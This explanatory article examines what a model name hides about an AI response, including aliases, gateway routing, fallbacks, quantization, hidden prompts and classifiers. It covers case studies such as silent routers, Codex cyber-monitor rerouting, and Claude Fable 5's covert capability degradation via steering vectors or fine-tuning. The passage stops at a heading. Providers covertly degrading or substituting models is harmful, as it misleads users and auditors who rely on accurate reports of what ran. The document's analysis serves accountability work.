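# Transparency of AI inference: which model, serving path and provider produced a response

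## What does a model's name leave out?

AI inference means running a trained model to produce a response. Few people run a model on their own computer. Most use an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. There they see a model name, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Transparency of inference concerns the facts behind that name for a particular response: which version of the model ran, what settings and safeguards were around it, and which companies handled the request.

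A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The company that trains it is the developer. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is "open-weight", and any company with suitable hardware can act as a host, running the model on its own machines and selling access. Hosts also sell access to closed models, whose weights are unpublished, under agreements with the developer. For example, Amazon's Bedrock platform has offered OpenAI's models since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A gateway is an intermediary that passes requests on to many developers and hosts through a single interface. Whoever sells the access is the provider, and an organisation that uses a model in its own product or decisions is a deployer. The serving path is all the companies, software and hardware that handled one request.

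### One request from start to finish

Suppose an insurer has put an assistant on its website, and a customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer's app comes first. It surrounds her question with instructions, perhaps adds passages from the policy documents, chooses some settings, and sends the whole to a provider along with the name of a model. The insurer can rewrite any of this overnight and the customer will see the same assistant in the morning. (Real requests skip some of the stages below, and providers arrange them in different orders.)

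The insurer may buy its access from a gateway such as OpenRouter, whose *Provider Routing* explains how the gateway chooses among the hosts that offer a given model. By default, it compares hosts on price, speed, reliability and whether their tool calls are well formed, then picks one at random, with most of the weight on those near the top. Hosts far behind still get a small share of requests so that the gateway can detect any improvement. Two customers who ask about burst pipes a second apart can therefore get answers from different companies' machines under the same model name. The insurer can restrict the list of hosts, but by default the gateway chooses.

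A gateway can also switch the model itself. In a fallback, another model answers because the requested one is blocked, overloaded or unavailable. Under OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the insurer lists models in order of preference. By default, any error, including an outage, a rate limit, an overlong prompt or a moderation flag, moves the request to the next model. OpenRouter includes the name of the model it used in the response. The insurer's engineers can read that name, but the customer using the assistant on the website doesn't see it.

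Next, the host (or the developer, if it serves its own model) has to match the name to a particular set of weights. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. When OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it made gpt-5.6 an alias for one of them, gpt-5.6-sol. On 7 October it moved chat-latest to a newer model, so an unchanged program that requested chat-latest the day before and the day after reached different models. (OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot", but it behaves as an alias.) The longest such record is for deepseek-chat, a name used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose after release, traced that name through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

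The form of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Product names in apps are even less specific. In its release notes for 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to "GPT-5.5 Instant" in ChatGPT and the API, but the product's name did not change.

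The host also decides when and where to run the request. A service tier is a class of capacity with its own speed and price. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed at a higher price. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may run some of those requests at standard speed, charge the standard rate, and show the tier as "default" in the response. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) cites Google's warning that customers who use its global endpoint cannot control which region processes a request. This can make the service unusable for a bank that must keep its data in one country.

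Many providers run a model with a safety classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers for prohibited content. Sometimes models with different classifiers have different names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that Fable 5 has classifiers that can block requests and Mythos 5 has none. But often a model has the same name on platforms that filter content differently. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own API lacks this filter. GPT-5 can therefore refuse a request on one platform and answer it on the other.

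A blocked request can also trigger a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a customer can ask the API to retry on another Claude model whenever a classifier blocks the first. Unlike many systems, the API names the model that produced the response, but that name can be misleading when the text is streamed. If the classifier intervenes midway, the opening message has already named the requested model, and the second model continues from the partial text. Only a marker in the middle and the usage record at the end show that two models produced the answer. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later turns of that conversation straight to the second model. Those turns carry no handoff marker because no handoff took place within them, so a developer has to check the "model" field and the usage record to notice the change.

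Some products have a built-in router, software that reads each prompt and selects a model for it, so the name on the invoice doesn't refer to a single model. Schmalbach describes two of these routers. Amazon's predicts how well each model in a family would respond, weighs that against cost, and returns the name of the model it chose. Microsoft's selects among eligible models according to a setting for balance, cost or quality, and in April 2026 Schmalbach found no documented record of which model it chose for each answer.

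Before the model processes the customer's words, the provider may add a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page links to the system prompt that this model uses on claude.ai and in the Claude apps, but elsewhere the text may be secret. In *The Silent Versioning Problem in AI Inference*, Skelton (2026) lists injected system prompts among the things that can change while an endpoint's name stays the same. He also lists the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that a model works on, and the template that arranges a conversation for the model. Skelton has a commercial interest because he writes for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells inference, but his list is a fair inventory of the software involved.

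A model's name also leaves out the precision at which its weights are stored. Developers mostly train and run models with 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores those numbers at lower precision, say 8 or 4 bits, to make the model cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits and about 35 at 4. Quantization adds some rounding error to every number, and OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts, depending on the method. It lets customers filter hosts by precision, from 32 bits down to 4, and "unknown" is one of the options. Abraham and Bucknall report that Together AI serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a disclosed 4-bit format, while Groq serves it without disclosing the precision. An undisclosed precision isn't necessarily lower, but customers can't tell whether it is.

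The code around a model can change its output even when the snapshot and precision stay the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the service encoded images for them, without renaming either model. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

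At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling software picks a token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The same model can give different outputs to the same prompt because this software usually picks at random, favouring the more probable tokens. Even without this randomness, tiny numerical differences between two runs can change which token is picked, and the rest of the text then diverges.

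Customers can often limit the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero or by fixing the random seed. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this reduces variation only within a snapshot and doesn't guarantee that the same snapshot will be there next month. The controls are also not always available. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doesn't allow a custom temperature or return token probabilities.

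A model's name also leaves out its reasoning effort, a setting for how much intermediate text the model generates before its visible answer. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists levels from "none" to "max", with defaults that differ by model, and puts the hidden text at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The insurer could have tested its assistant at "high" and deployed it at "low" to save money, with the same model name in both cases. Intermediary software may also translate the setting, so the effort the model applies can differ from the effort someone requested. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* equates "high" with about 80% of the request's output limit and "low" with about 20%. Inspect, the evaluation software of UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), turns "minimal" into "low" for xAI's recent Grok models, and "max" into "xhigh".

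Finally, the response passes back up the chain with some metadata, including token counts, the tier and a "model" field. People see less of this metadata at each level, and according to Schmalbach, developers see a model name while users see only the response.

### Who writes the "model" field?

The provider's software inserts the model name into a response as text, and the operator of that software decides what the text is. According to an answer on the forum for vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, under the heading *"served-model-name" and "model"*, an operator uses a launch option to set the name that API users see, separately from the model that the program loads. In the configuration file for LiteLLM, which is gateway software, the operator pairs a public name such as "my-model" with the model that handles the requests.

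Both features have legitimate uses. Companies want short, stable names, and they want to move a service to new machines without breaking their customers' code. But the same line of configuration could put a famous name on a cheaper model, and the response would look the same. That would be substitution, which means serving a different model, or an altered version of the advertised one, under the advertised name.

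Abraham and Bucknall therefore call the field "provider-asserted". Even when the field contains a dated identifier, they found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those of the system the developer evaluated. The assertion is more credible from a large developer, which has contracts and a reputation at stake, than from a shadow API, which may have neither. Shadow APIs resell access to proprietary models without documenting where they send requests.

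Even when accurate, the "model" field also leaves out most of what happened to the question about the burst pipe. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model identifier never change, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can. It says an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

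### Describing the whole service

One remedy is to stop treating the model as the thing that customers buy. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, propose a larger unit. They work on AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts of open-weight models and routes requests among them, and they define a hosted service as a tuple, an ordered list of eight entries:

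$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

| Symbol | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | Variant | The label of the model version, such as a dated release |
| $p$ | Provider | The company that offers the endpoint |
| $\pi$ | Protocol | The format of requests, responses and error messages |
| $W$ | Context limit | How much text the service accepts in practice |
| $C$ | Price | The price schedule |
| $L$ | Speed | The spread of waiting times and output rates |
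| $R$ | Reliability | How often requests fail, and whether software can recover |
| $t$ | Time | When someone measured all of this |

Under this definition, changing any entry makes it a different service. Because of the last entry, a measurement taken yesterday describes only yesterday's service. The context limit differs in kind from speed or price, because a host that halves it makes the service useless, rather than slightly worse, for a customer whose documents no longer fit.

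The definition suits a buyer comparing hosts on cost and performance, but it is incomplete for identifying what a service runs. It has no entries for precision, hidden prompts or safety classifiers, and $v$ is only a label, so two services could match on all eight entries and still run different weights. Li and colleagues recognize this and separate claims about a checkpoint (the exact released weights), a variant (a version that a provider names) and a family (a group of related variants). They decline to infer the checkpoint from a provider's label.

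Abraham and Bucknall describe much of what a model's name leaves out by sorting changes according to where they occur. Model-layer changes affect the weights, through further training, quantization, or distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The system layer covers the components around the weights, including system prompts, classifiers, document retrieval, tools, routing, tokenizers and the compute budget. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the API for the same model, and switches of model in the middle of a session. The layers can overlap. For example, the prompt on claude.ai is a system component, and it is also a reason why the app and the API can behave differently. Most of the changes that could have affected the insurer's answer are in the system layer, which a snapshot identifier doesn't cover.

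Such a change is a silent update if it affects the system's behaviour and the provider does not publicly disclose it. The repair to GPT-6 Sol's image encoding was not silent, because OpenAI announced it with a date and the names of the models. An unannounced change to a classifier would be a silent update if it affected the system's behaviour, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

A full account of what produced an answer identifies three things: the model, the computation and the company. The *model* is the snapshot that the weights came from. The *computation* is what the software did with those weights, including the precision, the prompt around the user's words, the safeguards, the effort and the sampling. The *company* is whoever ran the machines, along with anyone who handled the request on the way. Evidence that establishes one of these can leave the others unknown. The insurer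 might learn from its gateway that a certain host served the customer, and from the host that the snapshot was the right one, and still not know that the host ran it at 4 bits.

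## Who needs to know what produced an answer, and why?

The case for recording the serving path rests on an argument about governance:

1. An evaluation describes a particular version of an AI system.
2. The system that affects people is the deployed one.
3. Responsibility for an error depends on what ran and on who controlled it.
4. Only the provider can see what ran.
5. Therefore other people need a record of it that they can use.

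Most of this is correct, except the claim that only the provider can see what ran. Correcting it changes what kind of record would help.

### Do the premises hold?

An evaluation describes one version of a model, so last spring's test score may not apply to this week's service. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that a result about observed cases supports a claim about unobserved ones only if someone has evidence against the differences that could undermine the claim. A new build of the model is one such difference. Running the old build another thousand times gives a more precise estimate for that build but leaves the new one untested. The rule requires evidence from whoever makes the claim, but it doesn't imply that every update changes behaviour or voids the whole evaluation. Reynolds would reuse the task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules,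 and collect new evidence only for claims about the model's outputs.

The deployed system is the one that affects people, and it includes much more than a model. Reynolds gives the example of legal-research vendors who advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because of their design. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. Knowing the exact model version would not have closed the gap between the advertising and the results. Before applying a test result to a particular use, Reynolds wants the two to match in the system tested, the kind of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome measured and the period. A record of the serving path can identify the system, some of the conditions and the date, but it can't show that the insurer's customers ask the kinds of questions used in the test.

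The claim about responsibility comes from accountability theory. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) treat accountability as a mechanism in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. The mechanism fails if the forum calls the wrong actor to account. They argue that typically no one is in overall control of an AI supply chain. The insurer wrote the instructions, the gateway picked the host, and the host chose the precision, so at least three companies had some control over the answer. Some errors don't belong to any one company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from the way several companies' components interact, and may not appear until someone uses the combined system.

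That paper would divide responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. A record of the serving path is good evidence of contribution and some evidence of control. It contains almost nothing about what each company knew beforehand, which an investigator would have to find out from test reports, contracts and emails.

The premise that only the provider can see what ran is too generous to the provider. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor can't see. Companies generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn, but often nothing further. Hidden prompts are a good example. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can add instructions to a model and can see only its own. A host may therefore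 know the precision of the weights and have no idea which instructions came from the insurer and which from a software vendor in between. (An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is the exception, since it can see nearly everything.)

The chain can also differ from one request to the next, so a diagram of the insurer's suppliers won't show what happened to a particular question. Each company sees its own part of the path, and the people who rely on the answer see the least, so one provider usually can't write the whole record. Several companies have to contribute entries that someone can join together.

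Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) say in *Accountability Capture* that information supports accountability when it is relevant to the relationship in question, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever receives it. They also surveyed 100 professionals who work with algorithmic systems. In 87% of cases, the organisation already recorded information about its system automatically, most commonly to monitor or improve performance. Records for outsiders are different from these internal records, and people inside a company may resist making them. Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

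These are self-reports from an online panel about many kinds of algorithmic system, so the 23% doesn't transfer to companies that serve AI models. Most respondents who saw record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was for the better. Still, a record that a company can edit is weak evidence against that company. The argument's conclusion therefore also requires that people outside the company can check the record, or at least detect later changes to it.

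### What each party has to decide

*LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes transparency as a relation between information and its audience, which depends on the audience's role, its tools and what it needs to know. Specifying the audience is useful because demands for "more transparency" otherwise tend to become a list of everything anyone might want.

The customer with the burst pipe has to decide whether to rely on the assistant's answer or phone the insurer. It would help her to know whether the assistant consulted her policy, whether a weaker fallback model answered, and whether the insurer will stand by the answer. Knowing the snapshot identifier or the precision of the weights wouldn't change what she does. Schmalbach sensibly suggests that a fact about the route matters when it affects whether someone can trust, reproduce, govern or challenge the answer. If the answer turns out to be wrong,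 she also needs a reference number that lets someone else look up the other details.

That person is probably an engineer at the insurer, who has to find the fault. According to Schmalbach, the engineer usually starts with a log of the prompt, the response, some token counts and perhaps a model name. The log doesn't show whether a model alias had switched to a different version since the last test, whether a fallback answered, or whether the system looked up any documents. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that it is also hard to trace a bad answer to a unique source, because different inputs to an AI system can lead to the same output. The insurer needs to know the version that ran, the settings, the retrieved documents and any fallback. Most of all, it needs a list of what has changed since the assistant last got the question right.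 It doesn't need the model's weights, and it can learn that a safety classifier intervened without knowing how the classifier works.

Researchers need more exact facts, which they often lack. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 85 articles, of which 69 used OpenAI's services. Only five of the 69 were fit for reproduction. Missing version numbers were one of several obstacles. In one case, neither the original paper nor its accompanying files specified a model version, and the team that reran the experiment suspected that its possibly newer version of gpt-3.5-turbo needed different prompts.

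The problem is large because so much research uses models through commercial APIs. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that these APIs made up 77.7% of the language model citations in its sample of biomedical publications. It recommends that journals require an exact version string, much as clinical studies have to report drug lot numbers. When that is impossible, an approximate version and a date are still useful. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) observes that they can at least show when readers should definitely not assume that a model will behave the same way.

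A researcher who wants to rerun an experiment needs continued access to the model as well as a record of its version, because the model may be retired. Even with both, the output may vary, and according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) this is true even of open models that researchers host themselves. Researchers can usually ignore the price and the region of the data centre. The host's identity matters more, because some published papers have relied on shadow APIs, and their authors may not know which model they studied.

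An auditor has to decide whether an old evaluation still applies, but Abraham and Bucknall found that there is no public way to check that the deployed system is the one that was evaluated. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay from the nonprofit TAIRC, describes a hypothetical public agency that tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider may have updated the model, an alias may now point to a different version, or a safety policy may have changed. The answers may also vary at random, or the agency's test may be bad. The agency could rule out some of these explanations if it had a record of both runs. Otherwise, it can report what it observed on each date but can't responsibly say why the results differ.

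Besides the snapshot, the auditor needs to know which classifiers and hidden prompts were in place during the test and how they have changed since. Customers' names and the content of their conversations are mostly irrelevant. How much detail the auditor needs depends on the claim. The TAIRC essay suggests that a dated warning may be enough for a low-stakes demonstration, while a test that supports a consequential public service may need repeating after any relevant change.

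A regulator deciding where to place a duty needs to know who controls each component across an industry, and who could have prevented a given kind of failure. Records of individual responses are almost no help with this. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act in 2023 because a business that used a general AI service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended could have become responsible for training and testing requirements it had no means of meeting, while the company that trained the model had no such obligation. Individual records become important later, when the regulator has to establish whether a particular company broke the rule.

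### Four objections

Reynolds gives a good argument for testing a system's output and ignoring how it was produced. In a constructed example, a law firm tries an AI drafting assistant on its own requests and counts the defects that remain after its lawyers have reviewed the memos. If the defect rate is convincingly below the firm's 3% limit, the firm has what it needs for that type of request. It no longer has to ask whether the developer's benchmark predicts anything about its work, because it has measured the work directly.

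This is right, and many deployers would learn more from such a test than from a detailed record. But the result applies only to the assistant as it was during the test, and a later build may behave differently. A firm that can't see when the assistant changes has to keep testing it, which requires grading many answers when errors are rare. Suppose the insurer's assistant gives wrong answers 1% of the time and an update doubles that. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the insurer would have to grade about 2,300 answers from before the update and as many from after it. If it were notified of changes, it would know when to test. Such a notice is a much smaller demand than a full record of every response, and it may provide most of the benefit for a deployer with good tests of its own. Outcome tests also can't identify which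 company introduced the fault.

Most users don't want this information, which is another objection to providing it. Schmalbach agrees that a record should be easy for casual users to ignore. Long disclosures can also hide what matters. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the 50 different disclosure forms in US federal home loans, which overwhelm borrowers and don't curb predatory lending. It recommends writing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn them into something the public can use. *Transparent to whom* (2018) goes further and concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. These are good reasons not to put technical details under every chatbot reply, but they don't weaken the case for a record that engineers, auditors and investigators can open when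 they need it. The insurer also shouldn't be able to excuse itself by telling its customer that she could have checked the record to see which model she was talking to.

The more worrying objection is that disclosure often changes nothing. Shen and colleagues studied laws that require developers to describe their training data, and they identify three fallacies in those laws:

- **The specification gap.** The required facts can't achieve the law's purpose. A summary of a dataset doesn't tell a person whether the developer trained on her data. For that she would need a way to query the dataset.
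- **The enforcement gap.** Nobody makes sure that the disclosures are accurate. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled food products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible agencies later gave up on verification by random sampling.
- **The impact gap.** Companies comply without improving. When US companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, since they were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting.

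Each of these gaps has an obvious counterpart in inference, though the comparison is an analogy. A public list of the models a product might use wouldn't show the insurer which one answered. A host could declare 16-bit weights and run 4-bit ones. A cautious provider could attach "a fallback model may have been used" to every response, which would be true but wouldn't help anyone identify the model that produced a particular response.

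Shen and colleagues cite Ananny and Crawford, who questioned whether transparency for its own sake is an effective route to accountability. It probably isn't, so a requirement to record the serving path should start from a decision that someone has to make, and include a way to check the answer. Buyers can more often act on what they learn about inference than on what they learn about training data. If every good model learned from copyrighted books, a buyer who objects has no alternative. But an insurer that discovers its host is running an open-weight model at low precision can move to another host of the same model. Customers have fewer choices with a closed model, and a small customer of a dominant provider may see exactly what is wrong but have no leverage to change it.

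Finally, the law could make the seller pay for harm regardless of which system produced the answer. A review on the legal site Jotwell of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors has led to arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays without proof of fault, and enterprise liability, which falls on the whole business. If the insurer were strictly liable for its assistant's mistakes, the customer would have to prove what the assistant told her and what she lost as a result, but she wouldn't have to know that a gateway existed.

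This seems a better way to compensate her than any record. It would also give the insurer a reason to demand records from its suppliers, perhaps without a rule requiring them. But the insurer may have little bargaining power. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, disclaim liability for what happens through their services, and reserve the right to change those services at will. A large insurer might negotiate better terms. A small deployer would pay for faults it could neither see nor prevent, and would lack the evidence to recover the money from the company that caused them.

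Compensation is also only one response to harm. Hopkins and colleagues call it reparation and distinguish it from recourse, which halts the harm; repair, which corrects it; and prevention, which acts before it occurs. The insurer can switch the assistant off and pay the customer without knowing what ran. But repair requires its engineers to find out why the assistant gave the wrong answer, and until they do, the next customer with a burst pipe may get the same one.

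## What have providers changed behind an unchanged name?

A change at the provider can cause a bad answer even when the model's name stays the same, but the insurer's engineers will probably check their own recent changes first. Since August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek have each acknowledged at least one such change. Some were faults, others were safety measures, and one was the retirement of a model.

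A provider can announce a policy, such as sending certain requests to a different model, and can also tell a user when it has applied that policy to her message. In several of these cases the provider only announced the policy, so a user who had missed the announcement had no sign that anything was different.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025 many users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. In a report the following month, Anthropic blamed three overlapping faults in its infrastructure. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company as saying it never lowers model quality because of high demand, time of day or server load.

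The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made the fault much more common. InfoQ (2025) reported that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

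The second fault was a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It put odd characters and broken code into some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days, and from Sonnet 4 for just over a week. The third was a bug in a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip. The bug disrupted the step that limits the choice of next token to the most probable ones, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

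All three faults were in the system around the weights, so a response could carry the right model name and still be bad. Users noticed before the company did. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The faults were hard to detect partly because Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. One customer could see nonsense while another saw nothing wrong.

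A record of the server group, chip type and software build behind each response would have let customers sort their good and bad answers by those fields, which might have revealed a pattern sooner. It would also have given them some way to test Anthropic's denial. It would not have identified the compiler bug. The report is fairly credible because it contains embarrassing detail, but all of its evidence comes from Anthropic.

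### ChatGPT's routers

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 with a router. According to VentureBeat, the router assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users in an announcement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router's "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

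This was an accident, and OpenAI explained it within a day. Until then, users saw only the name "GPT-5" and couldn't distinguish a broken router from a disappointing model. Showing the variant's name and whether it had used thinking mode would have been enough to reveal the problem. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. He also announced that OpenAI was changing how the router chose between models. This deliberate change behind the same name got much less attention than the failure. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) treats the promise and the router change as part of a response to users' complaints.

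Seven weeks later, on 27 September, users on X complained that ChatGPT was sending some of their messages to a model they hadn't chosen. This time the router was working as OpenAI intended. OpenAI had said on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models within a month. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the pseudonymous user lex-au credits the discovery to telemetry, the technical data that an app generates as it runs. The data contained an undocumented model name, gpt-5-chat-safety.

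Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI had started testing a safety router that worked message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

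OpenAI had published its plan for the router, but it hadn't told users that the test had begun, and it had described a narrower trigger. The Decoder notes that the September post presented the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", whereas Turley's wording covered any sensitive or emotional topic. Paying subscribers who had selected GPT-4o, an older model that many of them preferred, were particularly angry. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they couldn't turn the routing off, and it wasn't clear when a switch happened. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater".

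Telling people "when asked" is weak disclosure, because they have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. Labeling each message with the name of the model that wrote it would have addressed the complaint about secrecy, but not the one about losing the choice.

### Rerouted programmers

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time, with automated monitors that looked for signs of hacking. OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that the monitors might affect developers and security professionals doing legitimate work, and offered trusted users a way to get fuller access.

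*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the system worked by April. When the monitors flagged a conversation, OpenAI sent the entire request to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user obtained trusted access or OpenAI lifted the restriction. The user saw a notice in the product, and the "model" field in the logs showed which model had answered.

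These notices seem to have come after the rerouting. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a statement that the company planned to add notifications to its Codex products "to make users aware that they are being rerouted". Until the notifications were added, a developer who compared GPT-5.3-Codex with a rival model could have been testing GPT-5.2 without realising it.

The monitors also produced false positives. Vaughan found dozens of reports from developers whose ordinary work had triggered a monitor, and OpenAI appears to have fixed a separate bug that flagged some users wrongly. Hidden rerouting makes false positives harder to correct, because a programmer can't appeal a flag she doesn't know about.

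### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but the two models differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 launched with two very different kinds of safeguards.

Anthropic announced the first kind prominently in its launch post. The company said classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts by competitors to distil the model. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer those requests, and users would be told every time. On the API, fallback was optional. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and expected them to trigger in under 5% of sessions.

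The share was much higher for some kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, includes results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming tasks. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. Anthropic disclosed next to the result that Fable 5's score included work by Opus 4.8.

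The launch post didn't mention the second kind of safeguard, but Anthropic described it in the system card (on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). This safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips.

#### What did the hidden safeguard do?

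Anthropic replaced the passage two days later, but Willison (2026) had copied the original. Unlike the other safeguards, this one would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". It would go on answering, less effectively. Anthropic gave three examples of the methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that software adds to a model's internal calculations as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
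- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights, often in a separate add-on, and leaves the rest alone.

The company estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It didn't specify which methods it used for which requests.

Some press accounts wrongly reported that the original safeguard sent requests to a weaker model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the program would "default to a less capable model". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* likewise describes Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. The original card ruled that out, and the revised card is consistent with it, describing the first version as having "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".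 The confusion is understandable because the replacement safeguard does send requests to another model.

If Fable 5 had secretly handed requests to Opus 4.8, an accurate "model" field would have revealed it. With the actual safeguard, the field could have correctly read "claude-fable-5", and only a record of the interventions applied to that response would have shown a difference. Fine-tuning, if Anthropic used it, would also have strained the company's promise that the weights behind a model identifier never change, because flagged requests would have run on the original weights plus some others.

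The safeguard also made part of the launch post misleading. Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. The hidden safeguard never caused a fallback, so any session it weakened would have counted among the 95%.

#### The backlash

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on the day of the release. Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components himself, and he pointed out that many ordinary software companies now do similar work. If Claude gave him bad advice about one of those components, he could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect.

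Ready may have overestimated his exposure, since Anthropic described a narrow target and a travel app is far from frontier development. But his argument about diagnosis doesn't depend on the safeguard triggering often. Once a developer knows that some bad answers are deliberate and unmarked, she can't rule out that any particular bad answer is one of them.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from people who often disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

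*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* separates two complaints in this outcry: that Anthropic was withholding its latest capabilities from AI research, and that it was doing so invisibly. Howard objects to the withholding, and his objection would apply equally if the restriction were clearly disclosed. The second complaint concerns transparency of inference, and it is the one Anthropic gave way on.

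#### The reversal

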